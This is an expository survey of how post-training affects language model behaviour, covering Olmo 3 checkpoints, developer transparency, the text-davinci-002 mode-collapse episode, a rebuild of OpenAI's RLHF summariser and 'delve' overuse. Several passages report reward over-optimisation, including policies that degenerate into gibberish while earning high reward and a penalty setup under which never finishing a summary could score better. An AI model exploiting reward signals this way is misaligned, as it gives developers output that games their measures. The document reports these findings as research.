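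Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes the way models use information they already represent internally. The study compares six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their finished versions. For three of them, including Olmo 3 7B, the developers had also released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, so the researchers could follow the change stage by stage. For the other three, they could measure only the total effect.

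The Allen Institute trained several versions of Olmo 3 7B from the same base model, so their behaviour can also be compared. Instruct is for conversation and Think is for explicit reasoning, while RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. If a verbal habit appeared in Instruct and Think but not in RL-Zero, supervised fine-tuning or preference training would be a more likely source than reinforcement learning. The versions also differ in their training data, so the comparison can only narrow down the possible sources.

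From two checkpoints alone, a researcher can work out only the ratio of a score gap to beta. The published settings include the value of beta, so the researcher can also estimate the gap itself.

Public weights also let other teams rerun tests on exactly the same model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) tested Olmo 3 and many other open models, and gives a snapshot hash for each, which identifies the exact files downloaded. Another team can use those same files even if the developer has since replaced the default version. Researchers have also used Olmo 3 to retest findings first made at other laboratories.

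No model in the table has both a full record and a large amount of human feedback. Researchers cannot use Olmo 3's data to study what happens when contractors, who may be tired, judge a model's advice. The 2022 InstructGPT paper describes contractors doing this kind of work but does not provide the data.

### Intended behaviour and actual rewards

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents about how the companies want their models to behave. They don't describe the reward itself, because they don't record which answers earned a high score, and little else is public.

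OpenAI's rules for teenage users show how many steps lie between a published principle and a trained model. The Model Spec sets out the principles. OpenAI then turns them into specific provisions in its safety policies, with stricter limits than for adults on topics such as eating disorders, and builds these protections into post-training. This requires decisions that the Model Spec doesn't contain: what each principle means for a particular conversation, which examples to write or generate, and how heavily to penalise a failure.

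Written guidance also leaves room for interpretation. InstructGPT's training raters had passed a screening test, worked from the researchers' instructions and could ask questions, yet any two of them still disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. The same problem arises when a model grades answers against a constitution. A rule against flattery doesn't specify whether "It's lovely that you care so much!" is flattery or ordinary kindness, so the reward depends on how the model classifies it.

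These documents are still useful for finding faults. If a model breaks a published rule, the developer probably did not want the behaviour, and an investigator can start looking for a badly designed reward or an unplanned side effect. When a model follows a rule, the behaviour is weaker evidence of its cause, because the rule may have shaped the training or raters may have happened to like the same thing.

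### Transparency scores and the EU's form

By one measure, developers have become more secretive overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for what they disclose, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. The 2025 index changed some of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may explain part of the fall.

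Each point represents one indicator, a yes-or-no question about whether a company discloses something. In the first edition, from 2023, seven of the 100 indicators concerned data labour, including wages and the instructions given to workers. Every indicator counted equally, so a company that disclosed nothing about its raters could recover points by publishing figures on energy use. This makes the total a poor guide to whether outsiders could explain a model's behaviour. The 2025 edition does list reproducibility among the weak points, and notes that companies tend to be more open about evaluations of capabilities and risks.

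The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. The form groups data by source, with categories for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, users, synthetic data and other sources. It has no category for preference data and no questions about raters or reward models, so a company could fill it in correctly without revealing whether people had ever compared the model's answers.

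The amounts given are just as uninformative. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest option on the form, "More than 10 trillion tokens". A preference dataset the size of InstructGPT's could grow a hundredfold without changing that answer.

Some of the other answers are more useful to an investigator. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. If Astra has a strange verbal habit, it would make sense to check those three for it. But the summary does not show which examples each model produced, or whether any of them also graded answers. OpenAI also states that it may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings, but does not say whether this includes their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It describes its data vendors' work in two sentences, one of which is about professionals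 who created examples of office work.

The AI Act also requires developers to document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. This could help an official investigation, but developers do not have to publish it.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies to them

Competition is the most obvious reason for withholding these details. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited the competitive landscape, along with safety, as a reason for leaving out the training method and the construction of the dataset. Preference data is expensive to collect, and a rival could train on it immediately. This is a good reason not to release the data for a current model, but a weaker one for a retired model, whose data would still interest researchers. IBM's score also suggests that a company can disclose a great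 deal and stay in business, though IBM's position differs from OpenAI's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that the major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent, and argues for stronger policy where critical information is missing.

Privacy is a more serious problem for the users who write prompts than for the raters. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts containing personal information, but a customer's prompt can be confidential without including anyone's name. Raters are easier to protect because a developer can describe them as a group, as Ouyang and colleagues did. They also thanked dozens of their raters by name in the acknowledgements.

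Contracts with data vendors may forbid a developer from publishing what it has bought. The EU form allows for this by requiring developers to name private datasets only if the names are already public. But a large customer can negotiate different terms in its next contract. Vendor confidentiality is also a poor reason to withhold instructions that the developer wrote itself, as OpenAI's researchers wrote those for InstructGPT.

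The strongest argument for secrecy is the risk of misuse, and it applies most to checkpoints. A copy of Astra saved before its safety training would presumably help attackers more readily than the finished model, and OpenAI rates even the finished model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, also treats protecting a model's exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety, because others could train on them to copy its abilities. These risks give developers little reason to hide the number of raters, the value of beta or the share of the reward that came from human preferences. Offering a model only through a company's own service makes misuse easier to stop, but Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in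 2022 that it could mean "reduced transparency and increased centralization of power".

Full disclosure would also help less with the largest models than it did with Olmo 3 7B, because few outsiders could afford to retrain a model of Astra's size with one suspected cause removed. For now, usually only the developer can run that experiment, and the public learns the result only if the company publishes it, as OpenAI has done for two unwanted behaviours of its own models.

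## text-davinci-002: a behaviour blamed on the wrong training method

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a form of supervised fine-tuning, but for much of 2022, people who experimented with the model generally assumed that the company had used RLHF. The model followed instructions, and OpenAI offered it to outside programmers through its API. By the time outsiders learned how OpenAI had trained it, some had spent months discussing its odd behaviour as an effect of RLHF.

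The mistake goes back to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published on January 27, 2022. The main text announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on the API and described RLHF as the core technique behind them. According to the footnote, the deployed versions had been trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI did not name the deployed models there or explain the difference. Its documentation later listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. In the InstructGPT paper, "InstructGPT" meant a model trained with RLHF, so most readers concluded that text-davinci-002 had been trained that way.

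### The random-number test

In November 2022 a writer known as janus published a post on the forum LessWrong about mode collapse in the model, and named RLHF as the cause in the title. The term is borrowed from image generators, where it describes a model that keeps producing the same few pictures. In a language model it means a drastic bias towards particular answers or patterns.

The clearest example involved random numbers. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and OpenAI's service showed users the most likely ones. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and stopped just before the number, so janus could read the probabilities directly instead of collecting thousands of answers. An older base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly and slightly favoured 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.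 When janus varied the prompt, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%.

No rater had an obvious reason to reward 97 over 64, so this looked like a side effect of training. But people are bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that imitates them should also favour some numbers over others. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 tended to favour the highest number. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, however, its numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's. The model could apparently still produce an even spread, depending on the prompt's format.

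The post also reported that when asked "Are bugs real?", the model kept replying that there was no one answer. If janus rewrote part of the reply, the model often returned to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. Raising the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities, made little difference at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9. But the example was weaker than it looked, because a reader who reran the question on its own found that the model began with "There", which usually led to the evasive reply, only 36% of the time. Another reader had expected about 90% after reading the post.

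RLHF was a plausible cause. Text prediction rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finding the highest-scoring answer, and a beta as low as InstructGPT's turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. The reward model also scores each answer separately, so it cannot penalise a policy for giving 97 to every user who asks for a random number.

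### The correction and the model index

Within weeks, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources had reported that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. The observations still held, but they could no longer be attributed to RLHF. Nobody had contradicted janus in months of conversations with dozens of people about behaviour "due to RLHF".

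OpenAI then described the method in its model index for researchers. It had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on answers from its models that raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". The index listed text-davinci-003, released on November 28, 2022, as the product of reinforcement learning with a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account of both models. Scale AI was in a position to know because it had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003.

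People's judgements had therefore still shaped text-davinci-002, because they determined which answers it was trained to imitate. But the model had not gone through reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores, the step that had seemed to explain the collapse.

### Comparing it with a model that did have RLHF

In March 2023, another researcher ran the number prompts on text-davinci-003 and on code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI had built both text-davinci models. Code-davinci-002 was a better baseline than davinci, which belonged to an earlier generation.

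The comparison used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. If the model gives number i the probability p(i), the entropy is the sum of −p(i) × log₂ p(i) over all the numbers. If all 101 numbers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the entropy is about 6.7 bits. If the number 97 has a probability of 70% and the other hundred numbers share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits.

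On janus's first prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. On a prompt that asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three, but text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer with a number in the range, which weakens the result. The researcher also compared the models on four prompts (two of janus's, one imitating a Python session and one imitating a command line) and found no consistent ordering.

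Another of janus's examples also occurred in a model without the fine-tuning. When asked to continue a joke story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, text-davinci-002 kept having the lawyer leave almost at once. The older base model davinci did the same in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature, which makes any model more predictable.

These results disprove the simple rule that RLHF causes this collapse and other training doesn't. They are weaker evidence about what RLHF does in general, because they come from a handful of prompts and one RLHF model. OpenAI also warned in the index that models trained with the same method might have learned from different data, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the algorithm. The researcher suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, might preserve variety in RLHF models, but the penalty would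 be weak with a beta like InstructGPT's.

### Sameness that entropy per token misses

One critic objected that the comparison measured the wrong thing, because a model may have many ways to word each sentence and still tell the same story every time. OpenAI researchers had once trained a model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Those stories might still have been as unpredictable, token by token, as other stories. The undated essay *Generative AI mode collapse* similarly argues that the loss of variety shows up only across many outputs, so casual users easily miss it.

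The critic proposed using embeddings to compare whole answers. Embeddings represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The researcher had already tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because answers that looked alike came out far apart.

Later work supports the objection. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' perspectives. Li, Shi and colleagues found that RLHF models concentrate probability on certain stretches of text that recur across their answers, and suggest that these act as an implicit blueprint for the whole answer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in wording and variety in meaning separately in Olmo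 3. On creative-writing prompts, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think version, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a test based on word choice alone would have shown more variety after training.

The same change can also seem like an improvement or a fault depending on the request. Scale AI praised text-davinci-003 for writing rhyming poems when asked, which text-davinci-002 largely failed to do. The critic complained that text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT kept rhyming after users told them to stop, and found text-davinci-002 much easier to steer. A test of random numbers would not detect either behaviour.

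### Why knowing the method did not settle the cause

The correction identified the last training step, but the top-rated answers used in that step came from earlier models. Jan Leike, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, said these were a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. It remained unclear how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. If RLHF had narrowed the outputs of some of them, text-davinci-002 could have become narrower by imitating those outputs, and janus's original explanation would have been partly right.

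The researcher behind the 2023 comparison thought this unlikely, because text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and did not show the collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so its behaviour is weak evidence about older models that may have used different data and settings.

Training a model only on top-rated answers can also make its output less varied, without any reinforcement learning. Suppose an earlier model hedges in half of its answers, and raters give top marks to 60% of the hedged answers and 20% of the direct ones. Three quarters of the top-rated answers will be hedged. If a new model trained on them hedges at the same rate, and the developer repeats the process with similar raters, the share rises to 90%.

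The human demonstrations are a third possible source. A contractor demonstrating a good reply to "give me a random number" has to write down one number, and nothing in the record shows that any other would have been just as good. A few such examples might have taught the model to favour one number. They could also have taught it more broadly that each question has one proper reply.

OpenAI could have separated these explanations by fine-tuning code-davinci-002 on the demonstrations alone, then on samples from each earlier model, and repeating the number test each time. Outsiders couldn't, because they had neither the weights nor the data. They can no longer rerun the original prompts either, because OpenAI shut down davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. The page lists code-davinci-002 twice, under March 2023 and January 2024.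 OpenAI has also withdrawn the model index, though an archived copy survives.

### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

LessWrong users were still arguing about this in February 2025, when one of them accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The accuser challenged others to find anyone who had avoided the mistake between the January 2022 announcement and the index. The length of that period was unclear, since the accuser dated the index to October 2022 and an earlier commenter dated it to late November. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly called text-davinci-002 the model from the paper, but conceded that the mistake was easy to make. This user thought individual researchers had done something to correct it, but OpenAI as an organisation had not done much. In the 2022 correction, janus had accepted most of the blame for treating an attractive guess as a fact.

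The footnote counts against the charge of lying, because it disclosed that the deployed models differed from those in the paper. The disclosure was still poor, because "slightly different" is an odd description of a method that leaves out reinforcement learning, and even a careful reader in the summer of 2022 could not have identified that method as FeedME and could have concluded only that it was unknown.

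### Later evidence on preference training and variety

The general observation has held up better than the explanation. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models consistently outperformed their post-trained versions on tasks that need unpredictable outputs, including random number generation and rock-paper-scissors.

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3's checkpoints to find the training stage at which the model's answers lose variety. They took 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, across 15 tasks, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

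| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two models. Instruct started from that narrowed checkpoint and regained some variety when the developers trained it on answers from a wider range of sources, but it then lost much more than Think did at the DPO stage. So a supervised stage can cause a severe collapse, as it may have done in text-davinci-002. None of these versions learned from a reward model trained on human choices, which limits what the figures show about RLHF. Some of the loss is desirable, because a better model gives fewer kinds of wrong answer. When the team looked at correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained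 on a set of short programming tasks and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Other researchers disagree about which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, which would account for much of the disagreement.

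One explanation puts the cause in the raters' taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias: raters systematically favour familiar text. They tend to prefer answers that a base model already finds likely, even between answers matched for correctness. The earlier formula for the best policy shows how this could reduce variety. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus a small bonus for familiarity, α × log start(y|x). Then

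policy(y|x) ∝ start(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Take two equally good answers that the starting model gives 60% and 40% of the time, and set α to 0.1. With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the more familiar answer's share rises to 69%. With beta at 0.02, the exponent is 6 and the share is 92%. More preference data would not help, since the reward model would only learn the raters' bias more accurately.

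Replacing the raters with AI judges may not remove the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges prefer text they can easily predict. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

Typicality bias explains stock phrases and familiar plots better than it explains janus's numbers. It should strengthen preferences that the starting model already has, but text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed largely unrelated to the base models' rankings, except that 42 ranked high in all of them. Something other than typicality bias must therefore have made 97 more likely.

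The optimisation can also cause a collapse that no rater would want. In *ECHO* (2026), researchers trained Llama-2-7B to rank options for a driving agent. The trained model put the right option first on 99.5% of unseen lists, but when it had to write text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating the non-word "textt". The ranking scores did not reveal this failure. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed under the same training.

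When training data is open, researchers can sometimes trace a repeated pattern to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché, stories with a man called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could search for the source of the number 97 in the same way.

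## Rebuilding OpenAI's summarisation model from its paper

OpenAI was much more open about an earlier project than about InstructGPT. In 2020 it trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit, and it published the raters' choices, which it did not do for InstructGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the training, which already used a reward model and KL penalty, as InstructGPT later would. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the system in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They got the same general results and listed 25 details they had to settle along the way.

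### Why they chose summaries

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders had struggled to rebuild InstructGPT. Small details can make the training unstable, each run takes a long time, and a general assistant's answers, such as 800 lines of generated code, are hard to judge. A bad summary is easier to spot because it usually misses the point of the post or makes something up. Summaries are also short, which speeds up training, although OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run still took about 320 GPU-days.

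OpenAI had also released far more material. The README for its code, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), links to the filtered Reddit posts and 64,832 comparisons, many with a confidence rating and the rater's notes on what each summary seemed to mean. The code runs the supervised model, the reward model and the finished policy, but OpenAI released only the 1.3-billion-parameter versions, and the README has no instructions for training them. Huang and colleagues consulted code from a 2019 OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues for parts of the training procedure. They also needed another base model, and used Pythia, an open family of models from the research group EleutherAI.

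The Pythia replication reused OpenAI's comparisons instead of hiring raters, so it repeated the training but not the data collection. The data collection would be harder to repeat, because Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to show raters and "chose what seemed best at the time". Many of those summaries came from OpenAI's own models, including earlier RLHF versions, so the Pythia reward models learned to judge text written by a different family of models.

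### Ending a summary

A language model stops by producing an end-of-text token. Training examples differ in length, so the code fills out the shorter ones with a padding token, which the training ignores. Programmers often use the same token for both purposes, but then the training also ignores the end of the summary, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using two separate tokens. The original paper mentions padding but not this problem, and a team that had it might well blame the reward model for favouring long answers.

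Unfinished summaries cause a related problem. The reward model produces a number at every token, but it is trained only on the number at the end-of-text token. The other numbers are meaningless, and in the rebuilt models they were almost always negative. A summary that never ends therefore has no valid score. OpenAI's released model always finishes within its limit of 48 tokens, so Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. Stiennon and colleagues don't mention a penalty. Without one, the policy would learn from meaningless numbers, and training would do less to keep its summaries short.

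The fixed penalty makes it more important to shift the reward model's scores, which OpenAI did after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The paper mentions this step, and Huang and colleagues did the same. Such a shift normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but the fixed −1 doesn't move with the other scores. Without the shift, if ordinary summaries scored around −4, the policy could score higher by never finishing a summary. Even with the shift, the penalty may not always deter this. In one printed example, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a complete and sensible summary −3.4, below the −1 for an unfinished one.

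### Keeping the updates stable

OpenAI trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the final score from an incomplete summary. The difference between the actual score and the prediction is called the advantage. If the network predicts 1.0 and the finished summary gets 1.5, the advantage is 0.5, and the update makes the words that led to that score more likely.

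OpenAI reported in its paper that it started the value network as a copy of the reward model. This makes the network's predictions reasonable from the first update, whereas an untrained network would give the policy misleading advantages. Huang and colleagues copied this choice and cite earlier evidence that it reduces drift, but they did not test the alternative. Stiennon and colleagues had tested whether the value network should share the policy's weights, and found that separate weights led to higher rewards.

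The original paper doesn't mention dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO uses the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, two passes over the same text give different probabilities, so the ratio differs from 1 even though the policy hasn't changed. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore switched dropout off at every stage.

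They tested the models with and without an optional step called reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. The step takes a few lines of code and comes from the code by Ziegler and colleagues. With whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries, and an AI judge preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well.

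Rescaling can also determine whether training works at all. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) tried a published method that rescales the reward model's scores using running averages, and their training often diverged suddenly. Rescaling the advantages in each batch worked much better, but the updates stayed about the same size even after the scores had stopped rising, so the model slowly got worse unless someone ended the run in time.

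### Details that were in the appendix

OpenAI had published some of the details that later teams guessed or misread. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote a million summaries. Huang and colleagues made "an educated guess" that OpenAI had cycled through the 116,722 posts from supervised training, which would mean using each about 8.6 times. Stiennon and colleagues explain in their first appendix that they used a larger set of 287,790 posts, minus about 5% held out, so each would have come up fewer than four times. A third team, in Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, used the development set of only 6,447 posts. The README links only to the smaller collection, so even a team that had read the appendix would have had to recreate the set of 287,790.

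Huang and colleagues also misunderstood the raters' confidence scores. According to Stiennon and colleagues, raters used a nine-point scale to show how confident they were that summary A was better than B, or the converse. A 1 was therefore probably as confident as a 9, but in favour of the other summary, and the uncertain choices were in the middle. The largest rebuilt reward models agreed with 79.5% of choices rated 1 and 76.5% of those rated 9, but with fewer than 60% of those rated 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues found it odd that the models did so well on what they called "very low-confidence" choices.

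Huang and colleagues also trained their reward models on more comparisons: 92,858, against the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues report. The extra comparisons probably come from later batches, which OpenAI describes as mainly for evaluation. The difference should matter little. In the original experiments, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so 43% more data would add only about half a point.

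Huang and colleagues also report a typo in the formula for the random starting weights of the reward model's final layer. OpenAI's paper gives 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the network, but the code uses the square root of that. Both may be right, since the paper's value could be the variance and the code's the standard deviation. But a programmer who used the paper's value as the standard deviation would make these weights 45 times too small in OpenAI's smaller model.

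That final layer also causes chance differences. Stiennon and colleagues found that its starting weights and the order of the data both affected the result, so they trained reward models with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best. The ten reward models that disagreed in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* shared a frozen base and differed only in this layer.

### How well the rebuild worked

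Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each. They used one learning rate, whereas OpenAI had tuned it for different models, and they included the failed runs. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, to compare the models' summaries with those the Reddit users wrote.

| | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's agreement with raters, Reddit posts | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
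| Reward model's agreement with raters, news articles | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | Just under 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| How often GPT-3.5 preferred the policy's summary | Under 20% in two runs | More often than for OpenAI's 1.3-billion model | Nearly 80% at best |

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons, so a reward model that agrees with them 69% of the time performs well. Overall accuracy on the Reddit posts varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 percentage points, but far more between batches of comparisons. The smallest reward models were right 51% of the time on one batch and 77% on another, and OpenAI published too little about the batches for readers to explain why.

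The smallest reward models agreed with the human raters more often than chance, but with GPT-3.5 less often than chance. Because GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, a policy that fully maximised its small reward model's score could still do badly in the evaluation.

The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models both beat OpenAI's released checkpoint, but they are at least twice its size. A fairer comparison for the larger one would be OpenAI's 6.7-billion model, which OpenAI never released. Human raters preferred that model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. The larger rebuilt model scored nearly 80%, but with a different judge, so the two scores don't show which model is better.

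### Matching a score and matching behaviour

The rebuild reproduced the trend that larger models score better at every stage of training. This is good evidence that the pipeline works, since a serious bug would probably have disrupted the pattern somewhere. It doesn't show that the rebuilt models behave like OpenAI's. Testing that would require giving both the same posts and comparing what they leave out, invent or copy. Huang and colleagues report no such comparison, although Stiennon and colleagues had measured copying from the post and asked raters to score accuracy and coverage separately.

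In both OpenAI's project and the rebuild, RLHF made the summaries longer, and the trained models still beat their baselines after the researchers controlled for length. That control lowered the win rate of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%. But many different summarisers could write longer summaries and win more often, and reward models with equal accuracy can still differ.

Two of the rebuilt 1-billion-parameter models moved much further from their supervised starting points than OpenAI's final policies did, although the projects' different base models make the comparison rough. Both projects used a beta of 0.05, but OpenAI's policies reached KL divergences of 18 and 14, while the two rebuilt models reached about 50 and 85. These two earned higher rewards than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of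 the time. The summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". When OpenAI deliberately over-optimised its own policies, one sample failed differently, beginning "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

With the same data and settings, some random seeds gave a usable small model and others gave gibberish. This is the study's strongest evidence that results vary between runs. Because Huang and colleagues published the failures, later teams know that the recipe sometimes fails at this size.

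### When the recipe is a software package

Most teams now train with existing packages such as TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. This avoids many of the bugs above, but the package also determines implementation details that the teams' papers may not report. Pan (2026) traced the history of seven such packages in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*. One common option raises the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability. It has a different name in each of four packages: `clip_ratio_high`, `epsilon_high`, `eps_clip_low_high` and `eps-clip-high`.

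Default settings are easy to overlook. TRL's default KL penalty is zero, and its default method of averaging the training signal over tokens changed in August 2025, which affects how much long answers count. A paper that reports only "TRL with default settings" leaves out the software version, which a reader would need to find out what those settings were. Reports on large models can also leave out methods. Across the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models, Pan found only 8 of the 13 recent methods that at least three of the packages include.

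Packages also differ in how they handle errors. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluation. When the function that calculates the reward crashes, the Verifiers package gives the answer a reward of zero, so the model may learn to avoid a good answer. TRL instead marks a missing reward as "not a number" (NaN) before it compares the answers. None of the 50 repositories reported the number of failed or skipped attempts next to the main score.

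The same model can score differently under different evaluation code. Masters and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7 on the MMLU benchmark with one team's code and 48.8 with another's. A perfect replica tested with the second team's code would appear to fall about 15 points short of the first team's result.

A comparison of PPO packages on Atari video games has the same problem. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), three packages averaged between 407 and 418 points on Breakout, while Tianshou averaged 20 and RLlib 2. Some of this difference may exist because Tianshou recorded every reward as at most one point. It averaged only 3.9 on BattleZone, where the three leading packages averaged about 20,000, but it nearly matched them on Boxing, where a punch earns only a point or two. The three leading packages also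 differed from one another, with averages from 700 to 1,124 on Bank Heist. These results come from games, so they can't show how far two chatbots would differ.

### When the same team runs it again

When one team repeats its own run, most of these differences disappear, and the results are often close. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds. The standard deviation of the main score was about 0.7 to 1 point for 7-billion-parameter models and under half a point for 32-billion-parameter ones. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that average scores stayed within 2 points of one another across three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the tests rather than the training.

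Other teams found more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied only the seed in supervised fine-tuning, and the results spread about twice as widely as the usual error bars suggest. The team realised that it had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small for it to detect. In *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two runs of one recipe differed by more than 2 points in mathematics, at least 13 times the spread in an earlier experiment with a simpler recipe. The same base model also scored anywhere from 65.6 to 67.8 on different machines, a similar difference. An error bar measured on one recipe or machine can therefore be badly wrong for another.

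Most of these studies measured scores on tasks with checkable answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studied behaviour more directly. It repeated five sequences of post-training on three models, with three seeds each, using training texts with different political balances. With every seed, training on an unbalanced mixture exaggerated the imbalance. But models trained on the same texts with different seeds could give different answers and receive different rewards. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, though the benefit depended on the model and the measure when reinforcement learning followed.

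## Why chatbots overuse "delve": outsiders reconstructing a training cause

The teams that rebuilt OpenAI's summariser could train on the choices of OpenAI's raters. OpenAI has not published the equivalent data for ChatGPT, so outsiders studying why it wrote "delve" so often have to use substitutes, such as other companies' models and recruited raters. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University, found mixed evidence that RLHF was responsible. Their *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that people prefer texts containing the kinds of words that chatbots overuse. The second result is weaker than it looks, and later work on open models suggests that different verbal habits come from different stages of training.

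### Finding the 21 words

Juzek and Ward started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They compared each word's frequency in 2020, before chatbots were common, with its frequency in early 2024. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common. Some, such as "omicron", had an obvious explanation, so Juzek and Ward worked down from the largest increases, discarding such words until they had 50 unexplained ones. But a word can spread for reasons unrelated to chatbots. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, though ChatGPT is not known for using it.

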